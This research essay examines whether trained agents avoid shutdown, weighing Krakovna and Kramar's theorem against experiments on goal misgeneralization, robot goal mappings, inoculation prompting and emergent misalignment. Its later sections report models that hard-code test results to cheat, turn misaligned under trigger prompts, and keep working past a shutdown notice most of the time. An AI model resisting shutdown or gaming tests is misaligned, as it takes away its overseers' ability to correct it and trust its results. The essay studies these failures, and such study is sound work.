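The model simulates training by adjusting $w$ in small steps so that the agent reaches the goal object more often. A term weighted by $\tau$ keeps the agent's choices somewhat random. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops once the goal's value is $1/\tau$, which is about 1.43 with the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698. At that value, the model predicts that the agent will reach a lone goal object about 81% of the time.

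If $w$ starts at zero, training on a goal $\phi_g$ gives any other object the value

$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi' \cdot K\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot K\phi_g}, \qquad K = SS^{\top}.$$

The matrix $K$ measures how similar objects are from the agent's point of view. We can work out some examples from the fitted entries of $K$ that Brown and Young publish.

| Object in the test | Value after training on a red cross | Value after training on a red diamond |
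|---|---|---|
| The training object | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Same shape, but blue | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Red ring | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Blue ring | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The first agent prefers the shape it trained on and the second slightly prefers the colour, which matches the direction of the preferences Brown and Young observed. The model's fitted values make a cross much more noticeable than a diamond, with red in between, and the model has no special rule for diamonds.

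The same calculation explains why early goals persist. Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross. After the first stage, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 because it is red, so the second stage only has to raise its value by 0.83. The agent ends up valuing red at 1.07 and the cross shape at 0.36. If it had trained only on the red cross, it would value red at 0.47 and the cross shape at 0.97. Both agents do equally well on the red cross, but they would choose differently between a red ring and a blue cross.

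Brown and Young measured the model's accuracy by comparing its predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies, using an error measure that is zero for a perfect match.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Treating all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Considering only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

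The last row shows the lowest error any score-based model could achieve, which requires observing each agent's choices. The full model closes almost four fifths of the gap between guessing and that limit, using 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its error was nearly as low, at 0.153, on training sequences left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two, with an error of 0.185, about half that of guessing.

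The order of training made little difference to overall accuracy, though it clearly mattered in some cases. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effect of order.

All the agents used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, and the researchers trained each one only once. The preference for shape probably comes from the type of network, since earlier studies found that image-processing networks of this kind favour shape over colour. Other networks might favour other features. The objects were simple combinations of a colour and a shape, which suits a model that adds up the values of features.

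### What the preferences imply about the draw

The consistent preferences are strong evidence against an even draw over rewards for individual states. Under such a draw, the reward for reaching a green ring in one maze would be unrelated to the reward for reaching one in another. Over 100 mazes, an agent would choose the two objects in most pairs about equally often, and scores for the objects would predict very little.

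But consistency does not rule out an even draw over objects. If training gave each agent a random value for each object, such as "green ring" or "blue plus", and these values applied in every maze, a set of scores would fit the agent's choices very well even though the scores were unrelated to its training goals. The evidence against such a draw is that the scores are related to the training goals, and that ten numbers per agent, computed from the sequence of goals, predict much of the result.

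The experiment is also relevant to shutdown, since reaching an object ends the run, although Brown and Young don't make this comparison. When an agent stands next to an object in a new maze, one action ends the run and the others keep it going, as in Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting. The agent can't get from this maze to any of its training mazes. It has about 50 squares to move between, and with the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, it could collect the reward of any square within about 45 steps often enough for the swap argument to work. An even draw over states therefore implies that it will pass the object by at least 98% of the time, even if the object is the one it trained on.

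Agents trained in this way reach their training object in new mazes. Every training run took place in a new maze, so they couldn't have learned the task otherwise. The theorem's formal conditions can therefore hold in a situation where its prediction is badly wrong, because the agent recognizes what ends its run as something it has learned to pursue.

For most unfamiliar objects, the agents behaved as the theorem predicts. Brown and Young report that the agents typically did not pursue these objects, and the average score was lower than the score for reaching nothing. An agent that wanders until the time limit has avoided ending its run, in Krakovna and Kramar's broad sense. But a simpler explanation is that these objects did not attract the agents, and the fitted model accordingly starts with a slightly negative value for every feature. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued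 more of the objects.

If the robot in the new wing learned as these agents did, its choice would depend largely on whether the dock or an alcove looked more like a pad, and much less on the number of alcoves.

### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

Brown and Young changed which goal their agents learned by changing the sequence of training objects. Another way to change the learned goal is to vary how often training includes situations where the intended goal and competing goals call for different behaviour. The minimax-regret training described earlier does this automatically by concentrating on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

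*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* illustrates the method with another mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy for "go to the cheese". The researchers call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly at the true goal. Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, because any policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

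Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and the best possible score on any level is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training always stops somewhat short of the best possible policy, and this mouse passes if the tolerance is 0.02. Suppose the mouse then enters a world where 99% of levels are distinguishing and pursuing the proxy can lose more than 0.5 on each of them. The first of the paper's two theorems shows that some policy can pass training within that tolerance and still lose more than $0.99 \times 0.5$, or about 0.5, on average in the new world.

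Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the levels to make the agent's shortfall as large as possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner, which raises the shortfall from 0.01 to more than 0.5. The second theorem shows that an agent whose worst-case shortfall is within 0.02 of the minimum has a shortfall of at most 0.02 under any mixture of the available levels.

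The adversary has to choose levels by regret, not just by low scores, because some levels may offer little reward to any agent. An adversary that looks for low scores can concentrate on those levels, where even an agent with the right goal does badly. The researchers show that training with such an adversary can still produce an agent with the wrong goal. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based training sometimes did so too, but less often with the more advanced methods.

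The theorems give conditions under which a wrong goal can survive training, but they don't predict which goal an agent will learn. The paper deliberately leaves out inductive bias. Minimax regret reduces the set of acceptable policies, so inductive bias has less effect on which one the agent learns. Minimax regret training also requires that the designers can train in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. An adversary with a simulator of the robot's training rooms could move the red pad from left to right until the robot stopped relying on position. The adversary could not correct the robot's behaviour in the new wing unless the simulator included something like the wing.

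### Agents that can lengthen their run

None of these experiments gave the agent a separate way to stay on. By contrast, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gave its coin-collecting agents a button that lengthens a run.

Thorstad gives an example in which a run lasts two steps and pressing a button adds three more. An agent trained with an ordinary reward for coins often learns to press the button, postponing its shutdown, because it can then collect both coins in the grid.

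Cullen and colleagues use a modified reward that penalizes the agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version, the reward for a run is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could collect in a run of that length, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run of the same length in a batch of ten. An agent that always presses the button and collects as many coins as it can earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^9$, or about 6.5. If it presses the button in five of the ten runs and still collects as many coins as it can, it earns about 8.2. So the best policy is to vary the length and collect as many coins as possible at either length.

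The researchers measure the result with two scores. The first, neutrality, is high if the agent is equally likely to choose each length:

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l).$$

With two possible lengths, an agent that presses the button half the time scores 1, one that presses it 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always presses it scores 0. The second score, usefulness, is the share of coins the agent collects, on average, out of those available in a run of the chosen length.

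Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), had already found that simple agents trained in this way in grid worlds became both useful and neutral. Cullen and colleagues obtained the same result with neural networks. They report that their agents' usefulness was higher than that of agents trained with a more conventional reward, by 11% with the learning algorithm PPO and by 18% with another, A2C.

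Those gains don't mean that the modified agents collected more coins. An agent that chooses a short run and takes the only coin within reach gets a perfect usefulness score, even though a longer run would have given it two coins.

The experiments show that changing the reward can remove a learned tendency to prolong a run, but they do not test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. The theorem concerns a choice whose outcomes training has left open, but these agents met the button during training. If pressing it led to more coins, an agent that presses it afterwards is doing what training reinforced. The theorem also requires that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training, whereas an agent in one of its training grids can walk back to squares it has already visited.

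Testing the agents in unfamiliar grids doesn't remove the difficulty. The squares would formally be new states, just as every maze was new to Brown and Young's agents. But an agent that has learned what buttons and coins do will probably treat a new button like the old ones, so the outcomes are not interchangeable in the way the swap argument requires. These results don't show what an agent trained without any button would do when it first encountered one.

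## Experiments on agents and robots that are told their goal

An agent whose goal mapping is an arbitrary table should do no better than chance on a goal input it never trained on, because nothing it learned about other inputs would help. Researchers often test goal-conditioned agents on such inputs, and the agents usually do better than chance, though worse than on the goals they trained on.

### Goals left out of training

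*Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) trained an agent to find targets in ten large simulated scenes, each with about 15 targets. The agent trained on one, two, four or eight targets and was then tested on targets left out of training. A run was a success if the agent reached the target in fewer than 500 steps. The agent succeeded more often when it had trained on more targets and when the new target was close to a trained one. Neither factor should matter if the agent stored each target as an unrelated entry in a table. Some of the benefit of closeness may be accidental, since an agent heading for a familiar target could come across the new one on the way.

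The learning method also affects how far an agent generalizes. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) compared methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, and plotted which goals each agent could reach in a pushing task and a lifting task. Agents trained with one method reached only goals like those in the training data, while agents trained with the paper's proposed method reached the widest range of goals.

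Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, compared a standard network with one that has rotational symmetry built in, on simulated robot tasks such as reaching a position and pushing an object to one. If $\rho$ is a rotation by a multiple of 45 degrees, the symmetric policy satisfies

$$\pi(\rho s, \rho g) = \rho\, \pi(s, g),$$

so if the whole situation turns, including the goal, the robot's movement turns with it. This excludes arbitrary tables by design, because the agent's objective for one goal position determines its objective for the rotated position. After training on only five recorded runs of the reaching task, the symmetric policy succeeded 90% of the time and the standard one 57%. Five runs cover only a small part of the possible positions, so most of the test goals were probably new. With ten runs the gap narrowed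 to 97% against 90%.

Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Flow Policy*, tested robots on goals outside the range seen in training. The robots learned five simulated tasks by imitating demonstrations, and received the goal as a few numbers, such as the position and orientation of the target object. The researchers' method retrieves a similar demonstration and works out the movement from that demonstration and the difference between its situation and the current one. On goals outside the demonstrated range, this method succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 30% for a standard goal-conditioned policy. On goals within the range, it succeeded 97% of the time. On two tasks with real robots, placing a mug and inserting a pipette, the new method succeeded on 50% of new goals and the standard policy on 18%.

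Even a 30% success rate is far above chance. If a robot could distinguish 100 target positions and were equally likely to pursue any of them, it would go to the right one 1% of the time. With the same 100 positions, a robot that succeeds 30% of the time is about 42 times as likely to go to the position it was given as to any other particular position. At 79%, the ratio is about 370. In the earlier bound, $c$ is then roughly 1/42 or 1/370, compared with 1 for a robot equally likely to pursue any position. The ratios are higher, and $c$ is smaller, if some of the failures happen after the robot has reached the right position.

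The results also depend on the type of network. Jung and colleagues replaced the simple network in both policies with a transformer, a more powerful design. Their own method's success on new goals rose from 59% to 69%, but the standard policy's fell from 30% to 20%. All four versions succeeded on 94% to 99% of goals within the demonstrated range. So agents that perform almost equally well on familiar goals can have quite different goal mappings.

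### Near goals and far goals

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals at most 10 metres away and then gave it more distant goals. Every method they tried succeeded less often as the goals got farther away.

They measure the loss by the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. In a simpler navigation task, this share was about 0.5 for several methods and about 0.8 for the best one. If the share stayed the same at each doubling, an agent that always succeeded at 10 metres would succeed about 51% of the time at 80 metres with a share of 0.8, and 12.5% with a share of 0.5.

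The best method learns a distance $d$ that always satisfies the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g) \leq d(s,w) + d(w,g),$$

for any waypoint $w$ between the agent's state $s$ and its goal $g$. An agent that minimizes such a distance can treat a far goal as a series of near ones. Myers and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, an agent of this kind that behaves optimally for all nearby goals also does so for distant ones.

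This is a weaker test than leaving goals out altogether, because the theory covers only new combinations of start and goal among places the agent already knows. The test is still evidence against an arbitrary table, which could assign an unrelated objective to each new combination.

### Codes, pictures and masks

The form of the goal input can matter as much as the learning method. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to grasp five objects and tested it on three others. They used three ways of telling it which object to grasp.

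| Goal input | Success with trained objects | Success with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| A code with one slot for each object | 13% | 20% |
| A picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
| A mask marking the object in the current camera view | 89% | 90% |

The code doesn't describe what an object looks like, and the slots for the new objects were always zero in training. But the arm also did badly with the trained objects, so its result with the new ones is only weak evidence about generalization. When given a picture, the arm learned the trained objects fairly well, but its success rate fell by more than half on new ones.

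The mask is a black-and-white image that the system updates at every step. A mask of a new object looks much like a mask of an old one, so the arm's goal input barely changes when the object is new. The mask must still mark the right object, however. When Wang and colleagues had a detector produce the masks from a written description, the success rate with new objects was 82% if the target was alone on the table, 79% with two objects and 67% with three. They blame the detector, which sometimes marked the wrong object and so directed the arm towards it. A robot like this can respond correctly to the mask and grasp capably, yet still pursue the wrong objective.

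### When the scene gives the task away

When a robot arm fails to follow a written instruction, researchers can record where the arm went. That record helps show what the arm was doing, which a success rate doesn't.

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. This training uses no reward, so a goal mapping fits it if the mapping accounts for the demonstrated movements.

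In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one of these models without ever giving it the instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same type of model trained with instructions. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups.

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
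|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task, so the model can identify the task from the image. In the Goal group, ten tasks share one arrangement of objects, and the robot may have to put a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. A robot that could do all ten tasks but guessed which one was assigned would succeed about 10% of the time.

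Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \leq H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side measures how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the scene reveals, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is once we know the scene. If every scene has one task, the right side is zero, so the demonstrations contain no evidence that actions depend on instructions. If a scene has ten equally common tasks, the right side is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

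An input-blind mapping therefore fits such data, because a single objective can reward whatever the demonstrations achieved in each scene. The Goal group rules out such a mapping, as the room with both a red and a blue pad did for the robot.

The training data therefore allow a mapping that ignores the instruction, but a model trained with instructions need not learn it. Lian and colleagues' ordinary model could not have reached 97.4% on the Goal group without using the instructions. The standard tests can't show whether it also uses them when the scene alone reveals the task, because a mapping that uses the instruction and one that ignores it would both pass.

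The model trained without instructions failed almost completely in unfamiliar simulated scenes, while an ordinary model of the same design succeeded 55.2% of the time. So ignoring the instruction works poorly outside training. But we can't tell from a success rate near zero whether the arm carried out some other task or just flailed.

### Nonsense instructions and missing objects

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the LIBERO tests to see what trained models rely on. In one task, the instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and place it in a basket. When the researchers replaced this instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movements. When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing and left its place empty, the arm still reached there and closed on nothing.

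The nonsense string is an untrained goal input in a familiar place, like "green" in one of the robot's training rooms. Given the string, the arm did what it had learned to do in that scene, as expected if its goal mapping were input-blind. An arbitrary table could have sent the arm anywhere.

The test doesn't show that the model ignores meaningful instructions, because a model might use every instruction it knows and rely on the scene only when it can't interpret one. The examples with the soup and the empty place are also ambiguous, since an arm could go to the usual place because of the scene or because the model associates the words "salad dressing" with that place. These examples illustrate the behaviour but don't include a count of how often it occurred.

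The researchers measured success after moving objects in the simulator. The success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero once an object had moved more than 0.2 units. A third model, $\pi_{0.5}$, still succeeded sometimes when objects moved up to about 0.4 units. On the Goal group with changed positions, it succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never succeeded.

New combinations of familiar instructions also caused failures. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but when a single instruction asked for both, it failed and replayed fragments of familiar movements. It could make the necessary movements but had no competent behaviour for the combined instruction.

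### Scene, remembered place or named object

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the scene or use the instruction to recall a place. They ran six models on five LIBERO tasks in which the arm must pick up a named object, and recorded where the gripper first closed instead of counting successes.

The researchers made two kinds of change. In one, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they left the scene alone and gave the instruction for a different object in view, which had been somewhere else when the model trained on that instruction. Three of the candidate mappings predict different results.

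| Mapping | Requested object moved | Different object requested in the same scene |
|---|---|---|
| Input-blind: follows the scene | goes to the old place | goes to the scene's usual target |
| Proxy: each instruction stands for a place | goes to the old place | goes to where the newly requested object stood in training |
| Intended: finds the named object | goes to the object | goes to the newly requested object |

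Moving the object doesn't distinguish the first two mappings, so the second change was necessary. The results below are percentages of 100 or 200 runs per model.

| Model | Object moved: went to its old place | Object moved: went to the object | New request: went to the scene's usual target | New request: went to the remembered place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
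| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 |
| $\pi_0$ | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA behaved as if they had an input-blind mapping, and SmolVLA mostly did too. The three $\pi$ models responded to the new instruction, but they went to a remembered place instead of the object. This is the proxy mapping, as when a robot treats "red" as "left" because the red pad was always on the left.

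Only $\pi_{0.5}$ reached a moved object, which it did in 42 of 200 runs. In 14 of those runs, the object was at a location the model had learned from other tasks, so the arm may have gone there for a reason other than the object's presence. When given a new request, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the named object in only 2 of 200 runs.

The input-blind behaviour probably doesn't occur in every kind of scene. OpenVLA-OFT has a reported average success rate of 96.8% over the four ordinary LIBERO groups. A model that scored 9.8% or less on the Goal group could average at most about 77%, so OpenVLA-OFT's training does produce models that use instructions where the task requires it.

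### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

The partial success of $\pi_{0.5}$ could mean that it usually fails to find the moved object, or that it finds the object and goes elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the parts of the network that process the object's name draw on each part of the image. In $\pi_{0.5}$, this link to the moved object was 6.4 times as strong as the image average. In the four other models they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. So $\pi_{0.5}$ located the object but often didn't go there.

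The instruction can affect the arm by two routes in this network. It can influence how the network processes the image, which then guides the movement, or it can influence the movement directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the arm reached the moved object in 200 runs, leaving out the ambiguous cases:

- with both routes open, 29 times;
- with the route through the image blocked, never;
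- with the direct route blocked, 64 times;
- with both blocked, 4 times.

The route through the image therefore steers the arm to the object, while the direct route steers it back to the remembered place. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, with the arm still reaching the right object in 199 of 200 runs. Training did not favor either route, because both led to the same place.

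A goal mapping assigns one objective to each instruction. $\pi_{0.5}$ fits this only roughly, because its behaviour after an instruction reflects two competing aims, one about the object and one about the place, and which one it follows varies from run to run.

The models' earlier training also affected the outcome. All three $\pi$ models started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, which links an object's name to its current position. After general robot training, $\pi_{0.5}$ still had this link, but $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST had lost it. All three then trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, which fit both "go to the object" and "go to the place", so the difference in how they treat moved objects came from what they had learned before. Choosing evenly among the mappings that fit the demonstrations would ignore this history.

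### When the image and the instruction conflict

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the scene always contained objects the model knew. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case, in which the instruction gives a direction, such as up or left. They trained a fairly small model, with about a billion parameters, on short movements paired with images and instructions. They then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image, in 100 cases for each condition.

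| Image given to the model | Movements roughly in the instructed direction | Average alignment with the correct movement (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The one paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Same scene, but not paired with the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

A random choice of direction would give 50%. With an image from the opposite movement, the model moved the wrong way in 65 of 100 cases. If the cases were independent, a random choice would do that badly only about twice in a thousand tries. So the image influenced the direction and often outweighed the instruction. The 63% with no image suggests that the instruction also had some influence. The model was therefore closest to the input-blind mapping but didn't match it exactly.

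It's less clear that the model competently pursued the opposite direction. If 35% of movements had been exactly right and the rest exactly reversed, the average alignment would have been −0.30. The actual average was 0.03, so the wrong movements were generally less direct than the right ones. Some of the errors look more like confusion than a different aim.

Lin and colleagues think part of the cause is an imbalance in the training data, since a demonstration may contain hundreds or thousands of images with matching movements but only one instruction. They created extra training data by cutting demonstrations into short movements, describing each in words and leaving out the images. A model trained first on a mixture of this data and ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 83.3% of real-robot tasks, 45 percentage points more than a model without that first stage. Training first on the image-free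 data alone also worked better than training first on ordinary demonstrations alone, so the benefit didn't come only from extra training.

### Lack of skill or a different objective

Many robots in these experiments failed by going smoothly to the wrong place, but some failures reflect a lack of skill. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing how $\pi_{0.5}$ generates movements without retraining it. The model builds a movement in small steps, and $v$ is the step it would normally take. Let $v_g$ be the part of that step that depends on the route through the image, and $v_d$ the part that depends on the direct route. The adjusted step is

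$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d,$$

which strengthens the pull towards the object and removes the pull towards the remembered place.

When objects were moved in the LIBERO Object group, the two adjustments raised the share of runs in which the arm reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success in the original scenes barely changed, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the strengths of the adjustments partly on start positions that also appear in the tests, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Still, the adjusted model used only skills it already had, so much of its earlier failure came from going to the wrong place.

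The adjustment didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name the model couldn't reliably link to the right object. The adjusted model also still struggled when the target was more than 30 centimetres from its old place, reaching it half the time and completing the task only 13% of the time.

An arm can also reach the right object and then fail the task. After changes of position in the LIBERO Spatial group, $\pi_0$ reached the requested target in 90% of runs but completed only 8.4% of the tasks. These figures don't show whether it lost its grip, which would be a failure of skill, or carried the object to a remembered destination, which would mean it had a different objective.

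These studies are relevant to Krakovna and Kramar's argument because they provide evidence about the mappings that training produces. None of them measures shutdown avoidance or power-seeking. The agents had no separate way to end a run, so they couldn't choose between shutting down and carrying on.

The behaviour of $\pi_0$ makes the earlier example, in which docks were always on the left, more realistic. A robot that learned the word "dock" the way $\pi_0$ learned the names of objects could drive into an alcove when told to dock. An observer who counted only shutdowns would record this as avoiding shutdown, even though the robot was not trying to avoid it.

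The experiments provide no evidence for or against a weak preference that the model has under every instruction, like the robot's slight liking for warm places. The arm almost always had a familiar object or a remembered place to go to, and either would normally outweigh such a preference.

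## What tests of language models show

Krakovna and Kramar did not intend their theorem for language models. When Turner criticized the result in a 2023 discussion, Krakovna wrote that it assumes standard reinforcement learning and that she had not expected anyone to apply it to these models. She said some version might hold for fine-tuned models but left that question aside. Turner at first saw no formal assumption that excluded fine-tuning, but he later conceded that fine-tuning penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

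Experiments on language models therefore can't confirm or refute the theorem. They can still show which kinds of goal mapping result from training, because users give these models instructions in words.

### How a language model differs from the robot

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text. They then fine-tune it by having it imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), by rewarding good answers, or both. So the model already responds in some way to almost any instruction before it receives any reward.

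The penalty for drifting helps to preserve these habits. Developers who use it maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\pi_0$ is the reference model. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

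Suppose the reference model stops 99% of the time when someone asks it to, and $\beta = 0.5$. If a goal gives 1 more reward for carrying on than for stopping, an agent without the penalty would always carry on. With the penalty, the odds of carrying on rise from 1 to 99 by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the model carries on about 7% of the time. If we swap the two rewards, it carries on about 0.1% of the time. The model usually stops under either goal, so the swap doesn't redirect its choice as Turner and Tadepalli's argument requires. The model is more likely to carry on than to stop only if carrying on earns at least $0.5 \ln 99$, or about 2.3, more reward.

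The theorem also requires recurrent states. If a model's state is everything it has read and written so far, the text only grows, so the model never visits a state more than once and the guarantee no longer applies. To recover it, we would have to group texts by some feature, such as "the task is finished", and the number of swaps would depend on how we chose the groups.

An instruction to a language model is a goal input in a looser sense than the robot's word, which arrives separately from what the robot sees. A language model reads the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the output of its tools as one stream of text, and it has to have learned which parts should set its goal. A request to shut down arrives in the same stream, so a model that ignores it may have a different goal, or may not have treated it as an instruction.

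### The same answers under different instructions

The most direct way to study a goal mapping is to keep the training answers fixed and change only the instruction given with them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned the model on short maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. It then answered other questions in Spanish capitals too.

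In another run, the researchers used the same questions and answers but added a system prompt, "You always speak in Spanish." When they tested the model without that prompt, it answered in English but often still in capitals. When the added prompt was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

Several mappings fit the run with the Spanish prompt, because the model saw no other system prompt in training.

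| Mapping | Language without the prompt | Capitals without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input-blind: Spanish capitals after every input | Spanish | yes |
| Separate entry for each input: other inputs keep their old behaviour | English | no |
| Spanish when told to, capitals always | English | yes |
| What the model did | English | often |

An even draw gives no reason to expect the third mapping, or to expect that a different prompt would reverse which habit carries over.

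Tan and colleagues think that the prompt works by making the Spanish less surprising. Supervised fine-tuning reduces a loss of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the sample answer. Suppose the model would write Spanish with probability 0.001 unprompted. The loss is then 6.9, and training has to change the model a lot. If the prompt raises that probability to 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and training changes the model very little. The capitals are surprising with or without the prompt, so the model learns them as a general habit.

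To test this, the researchers first taught a smaller model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capital letters, then fine-tuned it on answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. The prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct statement about Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct statement about capital letters. The effect of an input in training therefore depends on what the model has already learned it to mean, though not reliably.

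Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, only on programming answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result, and the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model cheated less under ordinary prompts and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four such prompts, it did better than before fine-tuning.

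Four unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. In four comparisons, instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the model before fine-tuning also tended to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test of flattery, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

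Both teams used only supervised fine-tuning, so their models imitated the bad behaviour without being rewarded for it. Tan and colleagues mention that Ariana Azarbal and colleagues reported in parallel work a similar benefit with reinforcement learning.

### Behaviour that only some inputs bring out

A model that behaves well after ordinary inputs can behave badly after others. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. But some prompts given after training could still bring out the misaligned behaviour, even one that only described the kind of code the model writes.

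Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such prompts systematically. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 25% when the system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python code. With the same system prompt, it was 22% for a mixture with 20% insecure code.

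The added training prompts left the same kind of weakness. Prompts similar in form to these triggered misaligned answers, even when they meant the opposite. Training the model on its own outputs or including its reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used this kind of prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. They also cite Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's misalignment persisted in certain contexts after further training with human feedback. The pattern therefore also occurs outside small fine-tuning experiments.

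These goal mappings agree with the intended mapping on most inputs and depart from it on inputs close to the bad training data, so they are neither input-blind nor arbitrary. Testing such a model only with ordinary instructions will not reveal the departures. The experiments scored answers to questions and did not test whether a model would pursue a bad aim over many steps or avoid shutdown.

### Models that kept working past a shutdown notice

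Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models resist shutdown, in an experiment that Thorstad describes. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

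The researchers then instructed the models, in the user's message, to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction made clear that the models should allow shutdown even if it interrupted their task. It fell to 2% only when the researchers said that this instruction had priority over all others.

The instruction's placement also mattered. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, quotes Schlatter and colleagues' finding that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. This is odd, because the system prompt is supposed to take priority over the user's messages.

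Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reran the test with clearer instructions in 2025. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained how to shut down, which was to keep calling the command for the next task. The models also stopped resisting when they were given a reason, that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped.

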